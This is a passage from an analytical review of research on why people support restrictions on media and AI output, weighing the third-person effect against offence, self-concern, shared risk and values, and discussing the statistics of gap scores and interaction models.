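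Another part of this explanation is the belief that other people need protection. Paternalistic attitudes were the strongest predictor of support for censorship in both of McLeod, Detenber and Eveland's models. For those who hold the protective view, this is among the most important results in the literature, because it links support for censorship to concern for others and not only to beliefs about media.

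The association between paternalistic attitudes and support for censorship deserves somewhat less weight than its strength suggests. People with paternalistic attitudes already think that others need protection, so it is unsurprising that they also tend to support censorship. The association leaves open whether beliefs about any particular content add much. It does fit poorly with the idea that people who support censorship are thinking mainly of themselves.

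### The classic censorship studies

Much of the early evidence concerns pornography. *Overrating the X-Rating* (Gunther, 1995) found that a majority of American adults thought pornography had worse effects on others than on themselves. The larger the difference people perceived, the more they tended to support restricting pornography.

Rojas, Shah and Faber (1996), in *For the Good of Others*, asked about pornography, violence on television and the media in general. For all three, people with a larger self-other gap were more likely to favour censorship, even after the researchers controlled for demographics, media use and other attitudes. For pornography, the gap was also related to willingness to act in favour of censorship. This matters because Davison's hypothesis was about action, while most later studies measured only what people approve of.

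In a 1997 study of rap music, McLeod, Eveland and Nathanson divided students into a group that heard violent lyrics, a group that heard misogynistic lyrics and a control group. The students estimated how such lyrics would affect themselves, other students at their university, the average person, and young people in New York or Los Angeles. They thought the lyrics would influence themselves least and the young people in New York or Los Angeles most. Students who saw a larger gap between the effects on themselves and on others tended to support censoring the music more. The students' ranking of the groups fits the protective view, but it fits the exposure rule equally well, because they may have assumed that young people in New York and Los Angeles listened to more rap.

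In *Restricting Gambling Advertising and the Third-Person Effect*, Youn, Faber and Shah (2000) asked people how far they agreed that gambling advertisements "have a powerful effect" on them, on many adults and on many children, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They also asked how far people agreed with restricting the advertisements and with banning them outright. The coefficients below show how each belief related to support for these measures after controlling for the other beliefs and for age, sex, politics, religion and gambling habits. A coefficient of .24 means that people one standard deviation higher on the belief were about a quarter of a standard deviation higher in support.

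| Whom the advertisements affect | Casinos: average rating | Casinos: link to support | Lotteries: average rating | Lotteries: link to support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oneself | 2.31 | −.01 (not significant) | 2.09 | .13 (not significant) |
| Other adults | 3.83 | .24 | 3.78 | .17 |
| Children | 3.36 | .29 | 3.42 | .19 |

People's beliefs about how strongly casino advertising affected others predicted whether they wanted it restricted, but their beliefs about its effect on themselves barely did. Beliefs about the effect on others were a clearer predictor for casino advertising than for lottery advertising. Youn and colleagues suggest that people may see casinos as the greater financial danger, and lotteries as useful because they help pay for public programmes. Gamblers were less willing than non-gamblers to restrict the advertisements.

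To the researchers' surprise, respondents thought the advertisements affected other adults more than children, even though campaigners against such advertising often talk about the young. Youn and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including that children see fewer of these advertisements and have less money to lose. When people judge who is most affected, they seem to consider more than how helpless others are.

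The study and Shah and colleagues' article evidently analyse the same survey, so they are less independent than their titles suggest. Both describe 194 adults from shopping malls in a large midwestern city in the winter of 1996, with the same average age and the same share of women.

### How strong the link is

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, give very different figures for third-person perception and for its link to behaviour. In 2000, Paul, Salwen and Dupagne combined 32 analyses of the perception and found an average effect of r = .50. The effect was smaller, but still present, in random samples and among non-students. In 2008, Sun, Pan and Shen analysed 106 studies and again found consistent support for the perception across different methods.

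Xu and Gonzenbach (2008), and later Feng and Guo, meta-analysed the link between the third-person perception and what people want to do about it. Benjamin Lyons and Ye Sun put the correlations in such meta-analyses at .11 to .15, depending on the behaviour. Their estimate appears in *Another Point of View* (2023), by Andsager, Banning, Chung and colleagues, a set of replies to Perloff and Shen's *The Third-Person Effect 40 Years After Davison Penned It* (2023).

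Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes with variation in another. The correlation for the perception is .50, so about a quarter of the variation in people's ratings of influence goes with whether the question is about themselves or about others. That is a large effect for social research. For the link to behaviour, the squares are about .01 and .02, so differences in the size of the gap between the two ratings account for only about 1% to 2% of the variation in how far people support restrictions or take other steps.

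A correlation that explains a small share of variance can still produce a visible difference in a poll. Suppose half of a population has a large gap, the other half has a small one, and half of the whole population supports a ban. With a correlation of .12, about 56% of those with large gaps would support the ban, compared with 44% of those with small gaps. A campaigner would care about this difference, but it would leave most of the support unexplained.

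Supporters of the protective view can reasonably reply that a low correlation doesn't make the belief unimportant. A correlation reflects differences between people, and a belief that nearly everyone shares can matter a great deal without producing many differences. For example, almost everybody thinks that drunk drivers are dangerous. How strongly people think so may barely predict whether they support laws against drunk driving, but the belief is presumably why most people support those laws. Similarly, if nearly everyone thinks that pornography or gambling advertisements sway others, that belief could sustain widespread support for restrictions even if the correlation is low.

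The reply is reasonable, but it means a correlation cannot confirm the view. Researchers would have to change what people believe about others and see whether their support for restrictions changes. Lyons and Sun point out that such causal evidence is scarce.

### Exceptions for news and politics

The link between third-person perception and support for restrictions is least reliable for news and political content. Researchers found that people who thought such content influenced others more than themselves were no more likely to support censoring press coverage of the O. J. Simpson murder trial, banning an advertisement that denied the Holocaust, or having an independent commission regulate political communication.

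This is a tendency rather than a rule. McLeod, Wise and Perryman list several studies that did find a link between the gap and support for election restrictions, including limits on election news, opinion poll reports and election-night projections of the result. For political attack advertisements, Wei and Lo found that support for restrictions was related to presumed influence on others but not to the gap. One exception outside politics is a study in Singapore, where Ho and colleagues found no link between third-person perception and support for censoring films with homosexual characters.

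The distinction between susceptibility and severity may explain part of the pattern. People who think that violent television makes others aggressive already see it as harmful, but people who think that an editorial changes others' votes may consider that influence a normal part of politics. They may also value political speech enough to put up with its effects, or distrust whoever would decide what to restrict.

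### From television to social media

Social media provide a closer comparison with AI, because a company writes the rules and applies them to what ordinary people produce. Riedl, Whipple and Wallace (2021) surveyed 1,022 American internet users in March and April 2019 for *Antecedents of support for social media content moderation and platform regulation*. They asked how much social media content influences, angers and upsets people. On a scale from 1 to 10, respondents rated the effect on other adults at 7.13 on average and the effect on themselves at 4.81.

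The researchers then measured support for platform moderation with statements such as "I support social media platforms prohibiting the publishing of certain kinds of content". Presumed effects on others predicted agreement (standardised coefficient .161), but presumed effects on oneself were not a significant predictor. A person who rated the effect on others at 9 would score about one point higher on a ten-point scale of support for moderation than an otherwise similar person who rated it at 4.

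General opposition to censorship was a much stronger predictor, with a coefficient of −.553. Political attitudes, including this one, explained 33.8% of the variation in support for moderation, and presumed effects on self and others added 2.7%. The comparison is a little unfair to the protective view, because the measure of opposition to censorship asked whether it is better to limit some offensive speech than to allow all of it, which is close to asking about moderation itself. Riedl and colleagues also entered presumed effects last, so any variation that both could explain was credited to political attitudes. If fear for others makes people less opposed to censorship, the 2.7% understates its role. Even so, people's general stance on speech clearly predicts their support for moderation better than their beliefs about influence do.

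Presumed influence did not predict support for more government regulation of platforms. For this part, however, Riedl and colleagues asked whether platforms had done more good than bad for the respondent personally and for society, and did not use the ratings of harmful effects on other adults. The result therefore does not show that the wish to protect others leads people to support company rules but not government regulation. The word "regulate" is also ambiguous. People who believed that platforms deliberately censor viewpoints were more supportive of government regulation, so some of them probably wanted the government to make platforms remove less.

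Earlier research on public support for government regulation had mixed results. Riedl and colleagues cite Jang and Kim, who found that people with stronger third-person perceptions of fake news were less supportive of regulating it. Cheng and Chen suggest that social media users may be wary of government regulation, and that presumed influence on others predicts their views better than the gap between presumed influence on others and on themselves.

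Chung and Wihbey (2024), in *Social media regulation, third-person effect, and public views*, extended the comparison beyond the United States with national surveys in the US, the UK, South Korea and Mexico between April and September 2021. They asked about government regulation of platforms and about moderation by the platforms themselves. Presumed influence on others and presumed influence on oneself both helped predict support for these measures, but their roles differed between the two kinds of regulation. This is less clear-cut than the American result, since it suggests that some people who want limits include themselves among those at risk.

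Chung and Wihbey also identified two beliefs that precede third-person perception, one about one's own ability to spot misinformation and the other about other people's ability. Someone who trusts herself to recognise a false story but doubts that others can has a reason to think the story will mislead them and not her.

### What the view predicts about refusals

The view first predicts that people will expect a chatbot answer or generated image to influence others more than themselves when being influenced seems undesirable. This gap should shrink or reverse for helpful output, such as encouragement to stop smoking.

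The prediction about support is easier to state as an equation:

support for a refusal = a + b × (presumed influence on others) + c × (presumed influence on oneself)

*a* is a person's starting level of support, and *b* and *c* are how much each belief adds to it. If people want refusals in order to protect others, *b* should be positive and *c* should be close to zero. A stricter version of the hypothesis says that support comes from the gap between presumed influence on others and on oneself, which would require *c* to be negative and equal in size to *b*. The results for casino advertising and social media moderation fit the looser version, because presumed influence on others mattered and presumed influence on oneself hardly did. The protective view doesn't need the stricter version, because a person can want to shield others without feeling superior to them.

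Support should also depend on whom people imagine making the request. It should rise if a survey describes the user as gullible or as someone who spends hours a day with a chatbot, and fall if it describes an expert. Describing the user as a child should raise support if people think children use the system and could be seriously harmed, but the gambling study gives reason to doubt that people always consider children the most exposed.

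Personal settings affect only the user who chooses them, so someone who wants refusals to protect others should find these settings inadequate. She might even turn the limits off for herself and still want them left on for everyone else.

Research on news and politics suggests that this view probably explains support for restricting sexual or violent output better than support for restricting political material. It is therefore less likely to explain attitudes toward the protest flyers and satirical poems in the Oversight Board's tests. It may better explain support for company rules, since presumed influence on others predicted support for moderation by social media platforms, and most refusals come from company policy. The view explains little about attitudes toward requests for weapons instructions, where people fear what a user already intends to do.

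If AI resembles older media, the gap between how much people think AI influences others and how much they think it influences themselves should correlate modestly with support for refusals, at roughly .11 to .15. The wish to protect others could still explain much of the public's support, but only if most people believe that AI output sways others and would want fewer refusals if they stopped believing this.

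## The view that offence, shared risk and values explain the support

People can want a chatbot to refuse a request without thinking that its answer would sway anybody. A man who finds a joke about a massacre revolting may not want the chatbot to write it, even if every reader would be just as revolted. A woman who asks a chatbot medical questions may want it to withhold doubtful advice because she might follow it herself. Others may believe that preventing harm matters more than free expression. Research on older media offers some evidence for each motive.

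### Offence without influence

Philosophers who write about free speech distinguish harm from offence. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that the state may limit a person's freedom only to protect others from harm, however immoral that person's opinions seem. Joel Feinberg's offence principle, from 1984, also allows limits on behaviour that causes emotions such as anger or disgust.

Jinguang Zhang (2023), in *Perceived offensiveness to the self, not that to others*, distinguished harm from offence to study support for censorship. Harm meant a change in viewers' behaviour, such as binge drinking after watching beer commercials. Offence meant displeasure, resentment or hurt feelings. Content can cause one without the other. For example, a racist joke may offend an audience without changing anyone's opinions.

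Zhang expected harm and offence to work differently because moral foundations theory holds that people make moral judgements through several separate kinds of intuition. One responds to the suffering of others. Another responds to degradation and often makes people feel that an act is wrong even if it hurts nobody. In a 1993 study that Zhang cites, Haidt and colleagues asked Americans and Brazilians about acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. People's wish to interfere depended more on whether the act would bother them than on whether they thought it hurt anyone. The flag example resembles the insults to flags and religions that fewer than half of respondents in the 33-country survey would let AI produce.

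In the first survey, 544 students in Hawaii rated from 1 to 7 how much pornography, portrayals of heavy drinking and media violence offended them, and how much they thought each offended other Americans. Support for censorship was 0.36 to 0.45 points higher for each extra point of their own offence, but only 0.09 to 0.16 points higher for each extra point of offence they attributed to others. The link with others' offence was not significant for pornography.

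The second survey, of 727 American adults, added questions about harm. The table shows the change in support for censorship, in points on a seven-point scale, associated with each extra point on a belief. Zhang controlled for the other beliefs and for age, sex and race.

| Belief about the content | Pornography | Beer commercials | Graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It offends me | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
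| It offends others | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.02 (not significant) |
| It harms me | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.03 (not significant) |
| It harms others | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Harm to others predicted support and harm to oneself did not, which matches the classic pattern and is consistent with the protective view. But offence to oneself was a stronger predictor for all three kinds of content, even violence, where people might be expected to worry most about imitators. Respondents also thought the content offended others more than themselves, though this belief did not add significantly to their support.

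Most earlier studies measured only presumed effects on attitudes and behaviour, so they could not have detected the role of offence. Offence's lead over presumed effects in Zhang's data may be somewhat inflated, though, because calling pornography offensive and saying it should be censored can both express the same dislike, while a belief about its effect on other viewers is a separate judgement.

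If offence explains support for AI refusals, people should support refusals most for output they find repellent, whether or not it would persuade anyone. They should object to a degrading image even if the user plans to keep it private, and worry less about a polite post that misleads its readers.

Whether a personal setting would satisfy people who are offended depends on what offends them. Someone who dislikes seeing such content can block it or not ask for it, but someone who objects to a machine producing it at all will want a rule for everybody. Zhang's questions do not separate these attitudes.

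### Worry about oneself

In *Third-Person Effect and Hate Speech Censorship on Facebook*, Guo and Johnson (2020) report an online experiment with 368 American university students. The typical student showed the usual third-person perception, believing that hate speech influenced others more than themselves. But students' belief that hate speech influenced them personally significantly predicted greater support for censoring it and greater willingness to flag it.

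In this research, being influenced by hate speech means becoming more prejudiced, not being hurt. Jhaver (2023), in *Bans vs. Warning Labels*, drew on Guo and Johnson's questions to ask people whether hateful online communities would worsen their own attitudes toward the groups under attack. Self-enhancement should make people reluctant to admit this. Yet the 1,023 American adults surveyed gave an average answer of 4.26 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint, so many evidently don't think of themselves as immune. The average for the influence on other people was higher, at 5.00.

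Guo and Johnson's result is unusual. In 14 studies that Chung and Moon reviewed in 2016, presumed influence on others almost always predicted support for censorship more reliably than presumed influence on oneself. But they also found that presumed influence on oneself matters more when people see an issue as closely tied to their own wellbeing. That could be important for chatbots, since people ask them about their health, money and relationships.

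If this explanation is right, people should want refusals mainly on subjects where they themselves rely on a chatbot and could come to harm. Most of them should be content with a personal setting, because they are worried about themselves and the setting protects them. People who distrust their own self-control would be an exception. Someone recovering from an eating disorder may want a limit on dieting advice that she can't switch off on a bad day. For her, this limit would not be paternalistic, because she consents to it.

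### Risks that people share

Some people may think that they and others are both at risk, which would produce a second-person effect. In 2019, Baek and colleagues found that people more strongly supported government intervention against fake news, and penalties for those who create or share it, if they believed it influenced both others and themselves.

*When it affects me* (2026) builds on that result with a survey of 400 South Korean social media users. The survey took place in August 2020, days after crowded demonstrations in Seoul had increased public concern about COVID-19. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much misinformation about the disease influenced others and themselves, and how much they supported banning or regulating such misinformation. The average ratings were 3.48 for influence on others, 2.31 for influence on themselves and 4.21 for support for regulation.

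Presumed influence on others was more strongly linked to support for regulation among people who felt more affected themselves. Each extra point of presumed influence on others went with 0.30 more points of support among people with an average rating for themselves, 0.48 among those one standard deviation above that average, and 0.11 among those one standard deviation below it. The last figure was not statistically significant.

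The paper overstates its case when it concludes that presumed influence on others leads to support only when people also feel affected. The average respondent rated the influence on themselves at 2.31, which is below the midpoint and leans toward denying any influence, yet presumed influence on others was still linked to support. The link faded only among people who felt nearly immune. The paper also cites a coefficient of −0.09 to show that influence on others does not matter by itself, but that coefficient applies to someone who rates the influence on herself at zero, which no respondent could do because the scale starts at 1.

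The paper's coefficients also imply that support for regulation was not clearly highest among people who felt affected. Among respondents who thought others were strongly influenced, those who felt affected and those who felt nearly immune supported regulation about equally. Among respondents who saw comparatively little influence on others, those who felt affected were about 0.65 points *less* supportive than those who felt nearly immune, perhaps because people who found a claim persuasive doubted that it was misinformation. The survey is therefore weaker evidence for a second-person effect than the paper's conclusion suggests.

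Zhang looked for the same kind of combined effect in nine tests and found none. If shared risk does increase support, it may do so only for some content. Misinformation during an epidemic is a likely case, because a false claim about masks that persuades your neighbour can make you ill even if you never believed it.

This possibility also complicates the protective view. A person may think a false claim sways others but not her, and still want it restricted for her own sake, because she will live with the consequences of what they do. A voter who recognises a deepfake may want it restricted for the same reason, if she fears it will decide the election. On a questionnaire, both would look like people who want to protect others.

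If shared risk explains support for refusals, people should want them most for output whose effects spread beyond the user, such as false health claims and election deepfakes. They should also count themselves among those at risk, as did one of Jhaver's respondents, who wrote, "We are all influenced by the things we see and hear". A personal setting would not satisfy them, because it would not change how others use AI.

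### Values about speech and about AI

People may also support or oppose restrictions on principle, whatever they think of a particular piece of content. Theocharis and colleagues asked 13,475 people in ten countries to weigh freedom of speech against the harm it might cause, on a scale from 0 (free speech) to 100 (protection from harm). Later in the survey, each person read a post that called its targets "filthy animals", and about 72% wanted the platform to remove it or suspend the account.

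In every country, people who leaned toward protection were more likely to want removal or suspension. The difference in probability between people at the 10th and 90th percentiles of the scale ranged from 11 percentage points in Slovakia to 30 in Sweden and the United States. Political ideology predicted support less consistently, with a difference of 14 to 24 points in eight countries and no detectable difference in Slovakia or South Africa.

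The group under attack mattered less. Support for removal or suspension ranged from 69% for attacks on someone's gender to 74% for attacks on someone's ethnic group. The group made more difference among Americans, 48% of whom supported these measures for attacks on gender and 60% for attacks on sexual orientation.

These results are good evidence that values explain the support. Respondents stated their priorities before they saw the post, and the pattern held in countries with very different laws on speech. But harm is part of the question about values, so someone who believes hateful posts easily sway readers has a reason to choose a higher number. Theocharis and colleagues report no measure of presumed influence that could separate this belief from the value.

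Jhaver's survey measured both presumed influence on others and support for free speech, and the results favour the protective view. It asked about banning online communities that often feature hate speech, violence or sexually explicit material. Presumed influence on others strongly predicted support for bans, with standardised coefficients between .40 and .47. Support for free speech did not significantly predict support for banning any of the three types of community, but it did predict support for warning labels, which let users decide whether to enter.

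The two studies probably disagree because they measured different things. Jhaver asked whether people support the First Amendment and whether even extreme views deserve to be heard, without mentioning any downside. Most people agree with such statements, including many who would ban a lot of speech. Jhaver notes a similar split in Riedl and colleagues' survey, where support for free speech did not predict attitudes toward moderation but opposition to censorship did. Values seem to predict support when a question makes people choose between free speech and protection, though such a question is close to asking about the restriction itself.

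Jhaver's coefficients may also overstate concern for others by including some worry about oneself, because the models left out presumed influence on oneself. People who presume a strong influence on others usually presume one on themselves too. In Zhang's second survey, presumed harm to oneself and to others correlated at .74 to .78.

Jhaver also asked people to explain their choices, and 434 gave answers detailed enough to classify. The most common theme, in 143 answers, was that people should be free to choose what they engage with. In 95 answers, people objected to the content on ethical grounds, saying, for instance, that hate speech is never acceptable. In 82, they worried that the communities would encourage bad behaviour, and half of those answers mentioned children. An answer could fall under several themes, and people do not always know their own reasons, but moral objections were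 at least as common as fears about influence.

The values explanation predicts that people who put free speech first will want fewer AI refusals on every subject, including for content they would never request. However, among Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's German and American respondents, those who cared more about free speech rated safety measures as slightly more important, perhaps because they do not regard AI output as speech. But the free-speech questions came from Riedl and colleagues, so they may have measured the general attachment to free speech that also predicts little about people's views on moderation.

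Values about AI itself could matter more. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that most participants in its two studies did not oppose using AI. Among those who did, most said their view would stay the same even if AI proved beneficial, which suggests moral conviction rather than a calculation of risks. If support for refusals rests on such convictions, evidence that AI output doesn't sway people should do little to reduce that support.

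That inference is weakest for chatbots. An earlier version of the paper's abstract limits the finding to art, companionship and legal work, three of the four uses studied. The fourth was chatbots, according to Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), so opponents of chatbots may be more willing to weigh risks and benefits than opponents of the other uses. Opposing the use of AI is also different from wanting an AI system to refuse particular requests.

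For *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) asked 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI. Five perceived qualities (risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability) together predicted 91% of the variation in how acceptable the uses were. Perceived dishonesty and unnaturalness may help explain why someone might accept an insult to the flag from a person but reject the same insult from a machine. The 91% describes differences between uses of AI, not between people, so it isn't comparable with the 1% to 2% that the self-other gap explains.

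### Whether values and beliefs about influence cause each other

Defenders of the protective view can reply that beliefs about influence may shape the values and feelings that seem to predict support better. For example, someone who comes to believe that hateful posts make readers violent may therefore start to rank protection above free speech and to find the posts offensive. If researchers then control for values and offence, they remove part of the belief's effect on support.

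Values can also produce beliefs. A person who finds pornography repellent may conclude that it must corrupt those who watch it. The earlier abstract of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* proposes that moral attitudes toward AI likewise shape what people later believe about its effects on society.

In Zhang's data, people who found content more offensive also thought it more harmful to others, with correlations of .42 to .56. For graphic violence, presumed harm to others correlated with support for censorship at .47, but its standardised coefficient was only about .24 once Zhang held the other beliefs constant. If offence arose entirely from beliefs about harm, the larger figure would measure their effect. Even then, harm to others would account for about 22% of the variation in support, against 41% for offence to oneself. For pornography the shares would be 18% and 53%. The reply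 can explain why the coefficient for harm to others is so small compared with that for offence, but not why offence correlates more strongly with support.

The reply deals more easily with the ten-country study, since beliefs about influence could have shaped how people weighed free speech against harm.

Values might also determine whether a belief about influence leads someone to support restriction. Jang's American study found no link between the self-other gap and support for regulating fake news. Jang suggested to PsyPost, a psychology news site, that people may not want their own speech limited just because others are vulnerable, and may prefer to educate those others. If so, two people who agree about how easily fake news sways the public could still disagree about whether to restrict it.

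Guo and Johnson's result is harder to reconcile with the protective view. The influence students thought hate speech had on themselves predicted their support for censoring it. It should not have done so if they wanted censorship only to protect others, whatever shaped their values. The South Korean survey raises a similar problem. The protective view best describes people who felt nearly immune to misinformation, yet their support for regulation hardly depended on how much they thought misinformation influenced others.

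The reply also creates a problem for those who make it, because if values can produce beliefs about influence, the classic correlations become less convincing too. People who wanted to restrict casino advertising may have disliked gambling first and then concluded that the advertisements must be swaying other people.

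## How to tell the two explanations apart

To tell concern for others from concern for oneself, researchers check whether support for restrictions correlates with presumed influence on others (O), presumed influence on oneself (S), or the gap between them. They have long disagreed about how to test this, and the method matters because a gap score can produce the same result whether people care about the gap or only about influence on others.

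### What a gap score hides

Most of the older studies used the self-other gap as a single predictor. Schmierbach, Boyle and McLeod (2008), in *Understanding person perceptions*, reviewed the methods of the major articles, and 57 of the 73 they examined subtracted one rating from the other. The model behind such a study is

support = a + k × (O − S)

where *a* is a starting level and *k* is how much support rises with each extra point of gap. Multiplying out the bracket gives

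support = a + k × O − k × S

The researcher has now assumed that an extra point on O raises support by exactly as much as an extra point on S lowers it. Feng (2017), in *Do Difference Scores Make a Difference on the Third-person Effect?*, objects that this is a hypothesis that researchers who use gap scores never test.

Suppose three people rate how much political advertising influences others and themselves, on a scale from 1 to 7. Ana gives 6 for others and 2 for herself, Ben gives 6 for both, and Carla gives 2 for both. Ana's gap is 4, while Ben and Carla have gaps of 0. A gap model predicts that Ben and Carla want the same amount of restriction, although Ben thinks the advertising sways everybody and Carla thinks it sways hardly anyone.

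The obvious repair is to enter the two ratings separately, as in the earlier equation for refusals:

support = a + b × O + c × S

In one dataset that Feng analysed, the separate ratings explained 60.2% of the variation in the outcome and the gap alone explained 7.8%. Few datasets will show such a large difference, but the gap can never explain more than the two ratings it is calculated from.

Some researchers kept the gap and added one of the ratings as a control, but the coefficient on the gap then reflects only the other rating. With S as the control, it is *b*, the coefficient that O would have had in the model with separate ratings. With O as the control, it is −*c*, the coefficient that S would have had, with its sign reversed.

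The "diamond model", which communication researchers borrowed from sociology, uses the gap and the sum of the ratings together:

support = a + g × (O − S) + h × (O + S)

Collecting the terms gives *b* = *g* + *h* and *c* = *h* − *g*, so *g* is half of *b* − *c* and *h* is half of *b* + *c*. The diamond model is the separate-ratings model written another way, and Feng found that both explained the same 60.2%. Mike Schmierbach, who once recommended the diamond model, makes the same point in his introduction to *Another Point of View*, writing that neither version can fit the data better, so fit cannot show which is right.

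The algebra also means that a positive gap coefficient, *g*, in a diamond study shows that O counts for more than S, but it would appear even if nobody compared themselves with other people. Sun, Shen and Pan (2008), in *On the behavioral component of the third-person effect*, used the diamond method in an online survey about three kinds of message. The gap predicted what people wanted done about each kind, even with overall influence held constant. But if only beliefs about others mattered, with *b* at 0.30 and *c* at zero, the model would still report a gap coefficient of 0.15.

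### Whether the gap matters at all

Chung and Moon (2016), in *Is the Third-Person Effect Real?*, criticized the statistics and also found logical weaknesses in the reasons researchers had given for expecting the gap to affect attitudes to censorship. A hypothetical case shows how such a reason could fail. A mother who thinks that a casino advertisement would tempt her son has a reason to want it off the air. If she decides that it would tempt her too, she no longer sees a gap between its effects on him and on herself, but she still has the same reason to want it off the air.

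They then estimated the average effect of the gap from 13 earlier studies with 6,414 participants in all, and reanalysed another dataset of 692 people. Presumed influence on others predicted support for censorship more strongly than the gap did.

That result counts against the strict gap version of the hypothesis, but the protective view never depended on it.

Neither the gap nor the separate ratings can show whether the two beliefs work together. For that, researchers add the product of the ratings:

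support = a + b × O + c × S + d × (O × S)

An extra point on O now adds *b* + *d* × S to support, so a positive *d* means that beliefs about others matter more to people who also feel influenced themselves. The first two rows below show how Rauchfleisch, Jungherr and Wuttke (2025), following Baek and colleagues, interpret the signs in *Explaining public preferences for regulating Artificial Intelligence in election campaigns*. The last row shows the pattern to expect under an older model, the influence of presumed influence.

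| Pattern | Name | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| *d* positive | Second-person effect | Beliefs about others matter more to people who feel influenced too |
| *d* near zero, *b* positive, *c* negative | Third-person effect | Support is highest among people who think others are influenced and they are not |
| *d* near zero, *b* positive, *c* near zero | Influence of presumed influence | Beliefs about others matter whatever people believe about themselves |

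A positive *d* does not guarantee that support peaks among people who think everyone is influenced, as the South Korean survey on COVID-19 misinformation showed, so a researcher also has to plot the predicted values. Some users of the diamond model also apply the term "second-person effect" to *h*, the coefficient on the sum, which is a different quantity from *d*, so two teams could get the same estimates from one dataset and still disagree about whether it contains a second-person effect.

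### A worked case from two elections

Rauchfleisch and colleagues used the model with the product term to study support for regulating AI in election campaigns. They surveyed 1,199 Americans in April 2024, about seven months before the presidential election, and 1,200 Taiwanese in late January, two weeks after Taiwan's presidential election. Respondents used seven-point scales to rate how strongly political campaigns affect them, how strongly campaigns affect voters in general, and how much they support regulating campaigns' use of AI. The researchers registered their hypotheses and method of analysis in advance.

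The survey questions were about the influence of campaigns, not of AI output. A respondent who rated the influence on voters in general as a 6 may have been thinking of rallies or television debates, and nobody judged a deepfake or a chatbot's answer. The outcome also concerned regulation rather than a company's refusals. The study is a clear example of how to use the model, but it bears only indirectly on refusals.

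| | United States | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Average influence on others (O) | 4.44 | 4.83 |
| Average influence on oneself (S) | 3.69 | 4.25 |
| Average support for regulation | 5.09 | 4.60 |
| Coefficient on O × S | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.07 |
| Coefficient on general AI risk | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Coefficient on general AI benefit | −0.12 | 0.12 |

Third-person perception appeared in both countries, with average gaps of 0.75 points in the United States and 0.58 in Taiwan, but its link with support differed. In Taiwan, the coefficient on the product of S and O was positive, and support was strongest among people who thought campaigns affected both them and others, which is a second-person effect. Each additional point of O went with about 0.22 more points of support among people one standard deviation above the average on S than among people one standard deviation below it.

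Among Americans, the product had no significant effect. The coefficients were 0.31 for O and −0.08 for S, which is a third-person effect by the rule above. Rauchfleisch and colleagues measured each rating relative to its average, so these coefficients describe a respondent with typical beliefs rather than an impossible one who rates influence at zero.

They explain the difference by saying that American partisans saw AI in campaigns as the other side's problem, while the Taiwanese saw disinformation, much of it attributed to China, as a threat to everyone. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and the surveys also took place at different times. The confidence intervals for the two product coefficients overlap (−0.01 to 0.06 in the United States, 0.04 to 0.10 in Taiwan), so the contrast between the countries is less sharp than the two names suggest.

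The American coefficients can be rewritten in the diamond form. Half of 0.31 − (−0.08) is 0.195, and half of 0.31 + (−0.08) is 0.115, so

0.31 × O − 0.08 × S = 0.195 × (O − S) + 0.115 × (O + S)

The coefficients on the right add up to those on the left, since 0.195 + 0.115 = 0.31 for O and −0.195 + 0.115 = −0.08 for S, so both sides predict the same support for every respondent. On the left, support depends mostly on beliefs about others, with a small deduction for people who feel influenced themselves. On the right, support seems to depend mainly on the gap and less on overall influence.

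With the coefficients applied, Ana's beliefs contribute 1.70 points to her predicted support, Ben's contribute 1.38 and Carla's 0.46. Ben, who thinks everyone is swayed, ends up much closer to Ana than to Carla, although a gap score would have put him level with Carla. Supporters and opponents here differ mainly in whether they think other people are influenced.

The strict gap hypothesis requires a coefficient on S of about −0.31. The confidence interval is −0.14 to −0.01, so the strict version fails even in the country with a third-person effect. The small negative coefficient may not come from a feeling of superiority, either. Schmierbach points out that people who see more effect on themselves may simply use the content more and resist limits on it, which could well be true of people who follow politics closely.

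A gap score would have been a noisier measure of these respondents' beliefs as well. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences between people and not random error. For two ratings with the same spread and the same reliability, the reliability of the gap is

(reliability of each rating − correlation between them) ÷ (1 − correlation between them)

The American ratings had reliabilities of 0.87 and 0.84, and the published averages and test statistics imply a correlation of about 0.56 between them. If both reliabilities are taken as 0.85, the gap between the ratings has a reliability of only about 0.66, because subtraction removes much of what the ratings share but keeps the errors of both. Measurement error tends to weaken correlations, so it may be one reason the gap predicts support for restrictions so weakly in the meta-analyses.

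### How much support the belief could account for

The American figures allow a rough estimate of what would happen if people stopped thinking that others are more easily influenced. Suppose that the average rating for others fell from 4.44 to 3.69, the average that Americans gave themselves. That is a drop of 0.75 points, and each point is worth 0.31 points of support:

5.09 − 0.31 × (4.44 − 3.69) = 5.09 − 0.23 = 4.86

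Closing the gap would move average support about a fifth of the way down to 4, the midpoint of the scale, leaving it well above that point. Even if every respondent gave others the lowest possible rating, 1, predicted support would fall only to about 4.02, though few people give ratings near 1 and the linear relationship may not hold there.

A belief that nearly everyone shares, such as the belief that drunk drivers are dangerous, can sustain support for regulation without predicting who supports it most. Anything respondents have in common contributes to the average of 5.09, which the model does not explain. The model therefore does not show that the belief being studied explains only a fifth of the support. Conversely, a belief can distinguish strong supporters from weak ones and still have little to do with why most people support regulation.

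The sum also assumes that beliefs about others cause support. Rauchfleisch and colleagues say that surveys taken at one moment cannot establish this. Schmierbach lists ways the gap and support for restrictions could be correlated without either causing the other. People who habitually think themselves better than average may also like telling others what to watch. Vivid examples, such as a news story that blames a shooting on a video game, may both persuade people that media sway others and make them favour restrictions. Lyons and Sun add that an interest in politics could produce both a larger gap and more willingness to act. In all these cases, lowering O would not change support.

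General worry about AI predicted support for limits at least as well as beliefs about other voters (O) did. In the United States, each extra point of perceived AI risk was associated with 0.34 more points of support, compared with 0.31 for O. The two scales had almost the same spread, so the comparison is fair. In Taiwan the figure for risk was 0.50. The risk questions were about the economy, the military and decision-making, which have little to do with gullible voters. This supports the broadest form of the rival explanation, that people want limits partly because of what they think of AI.

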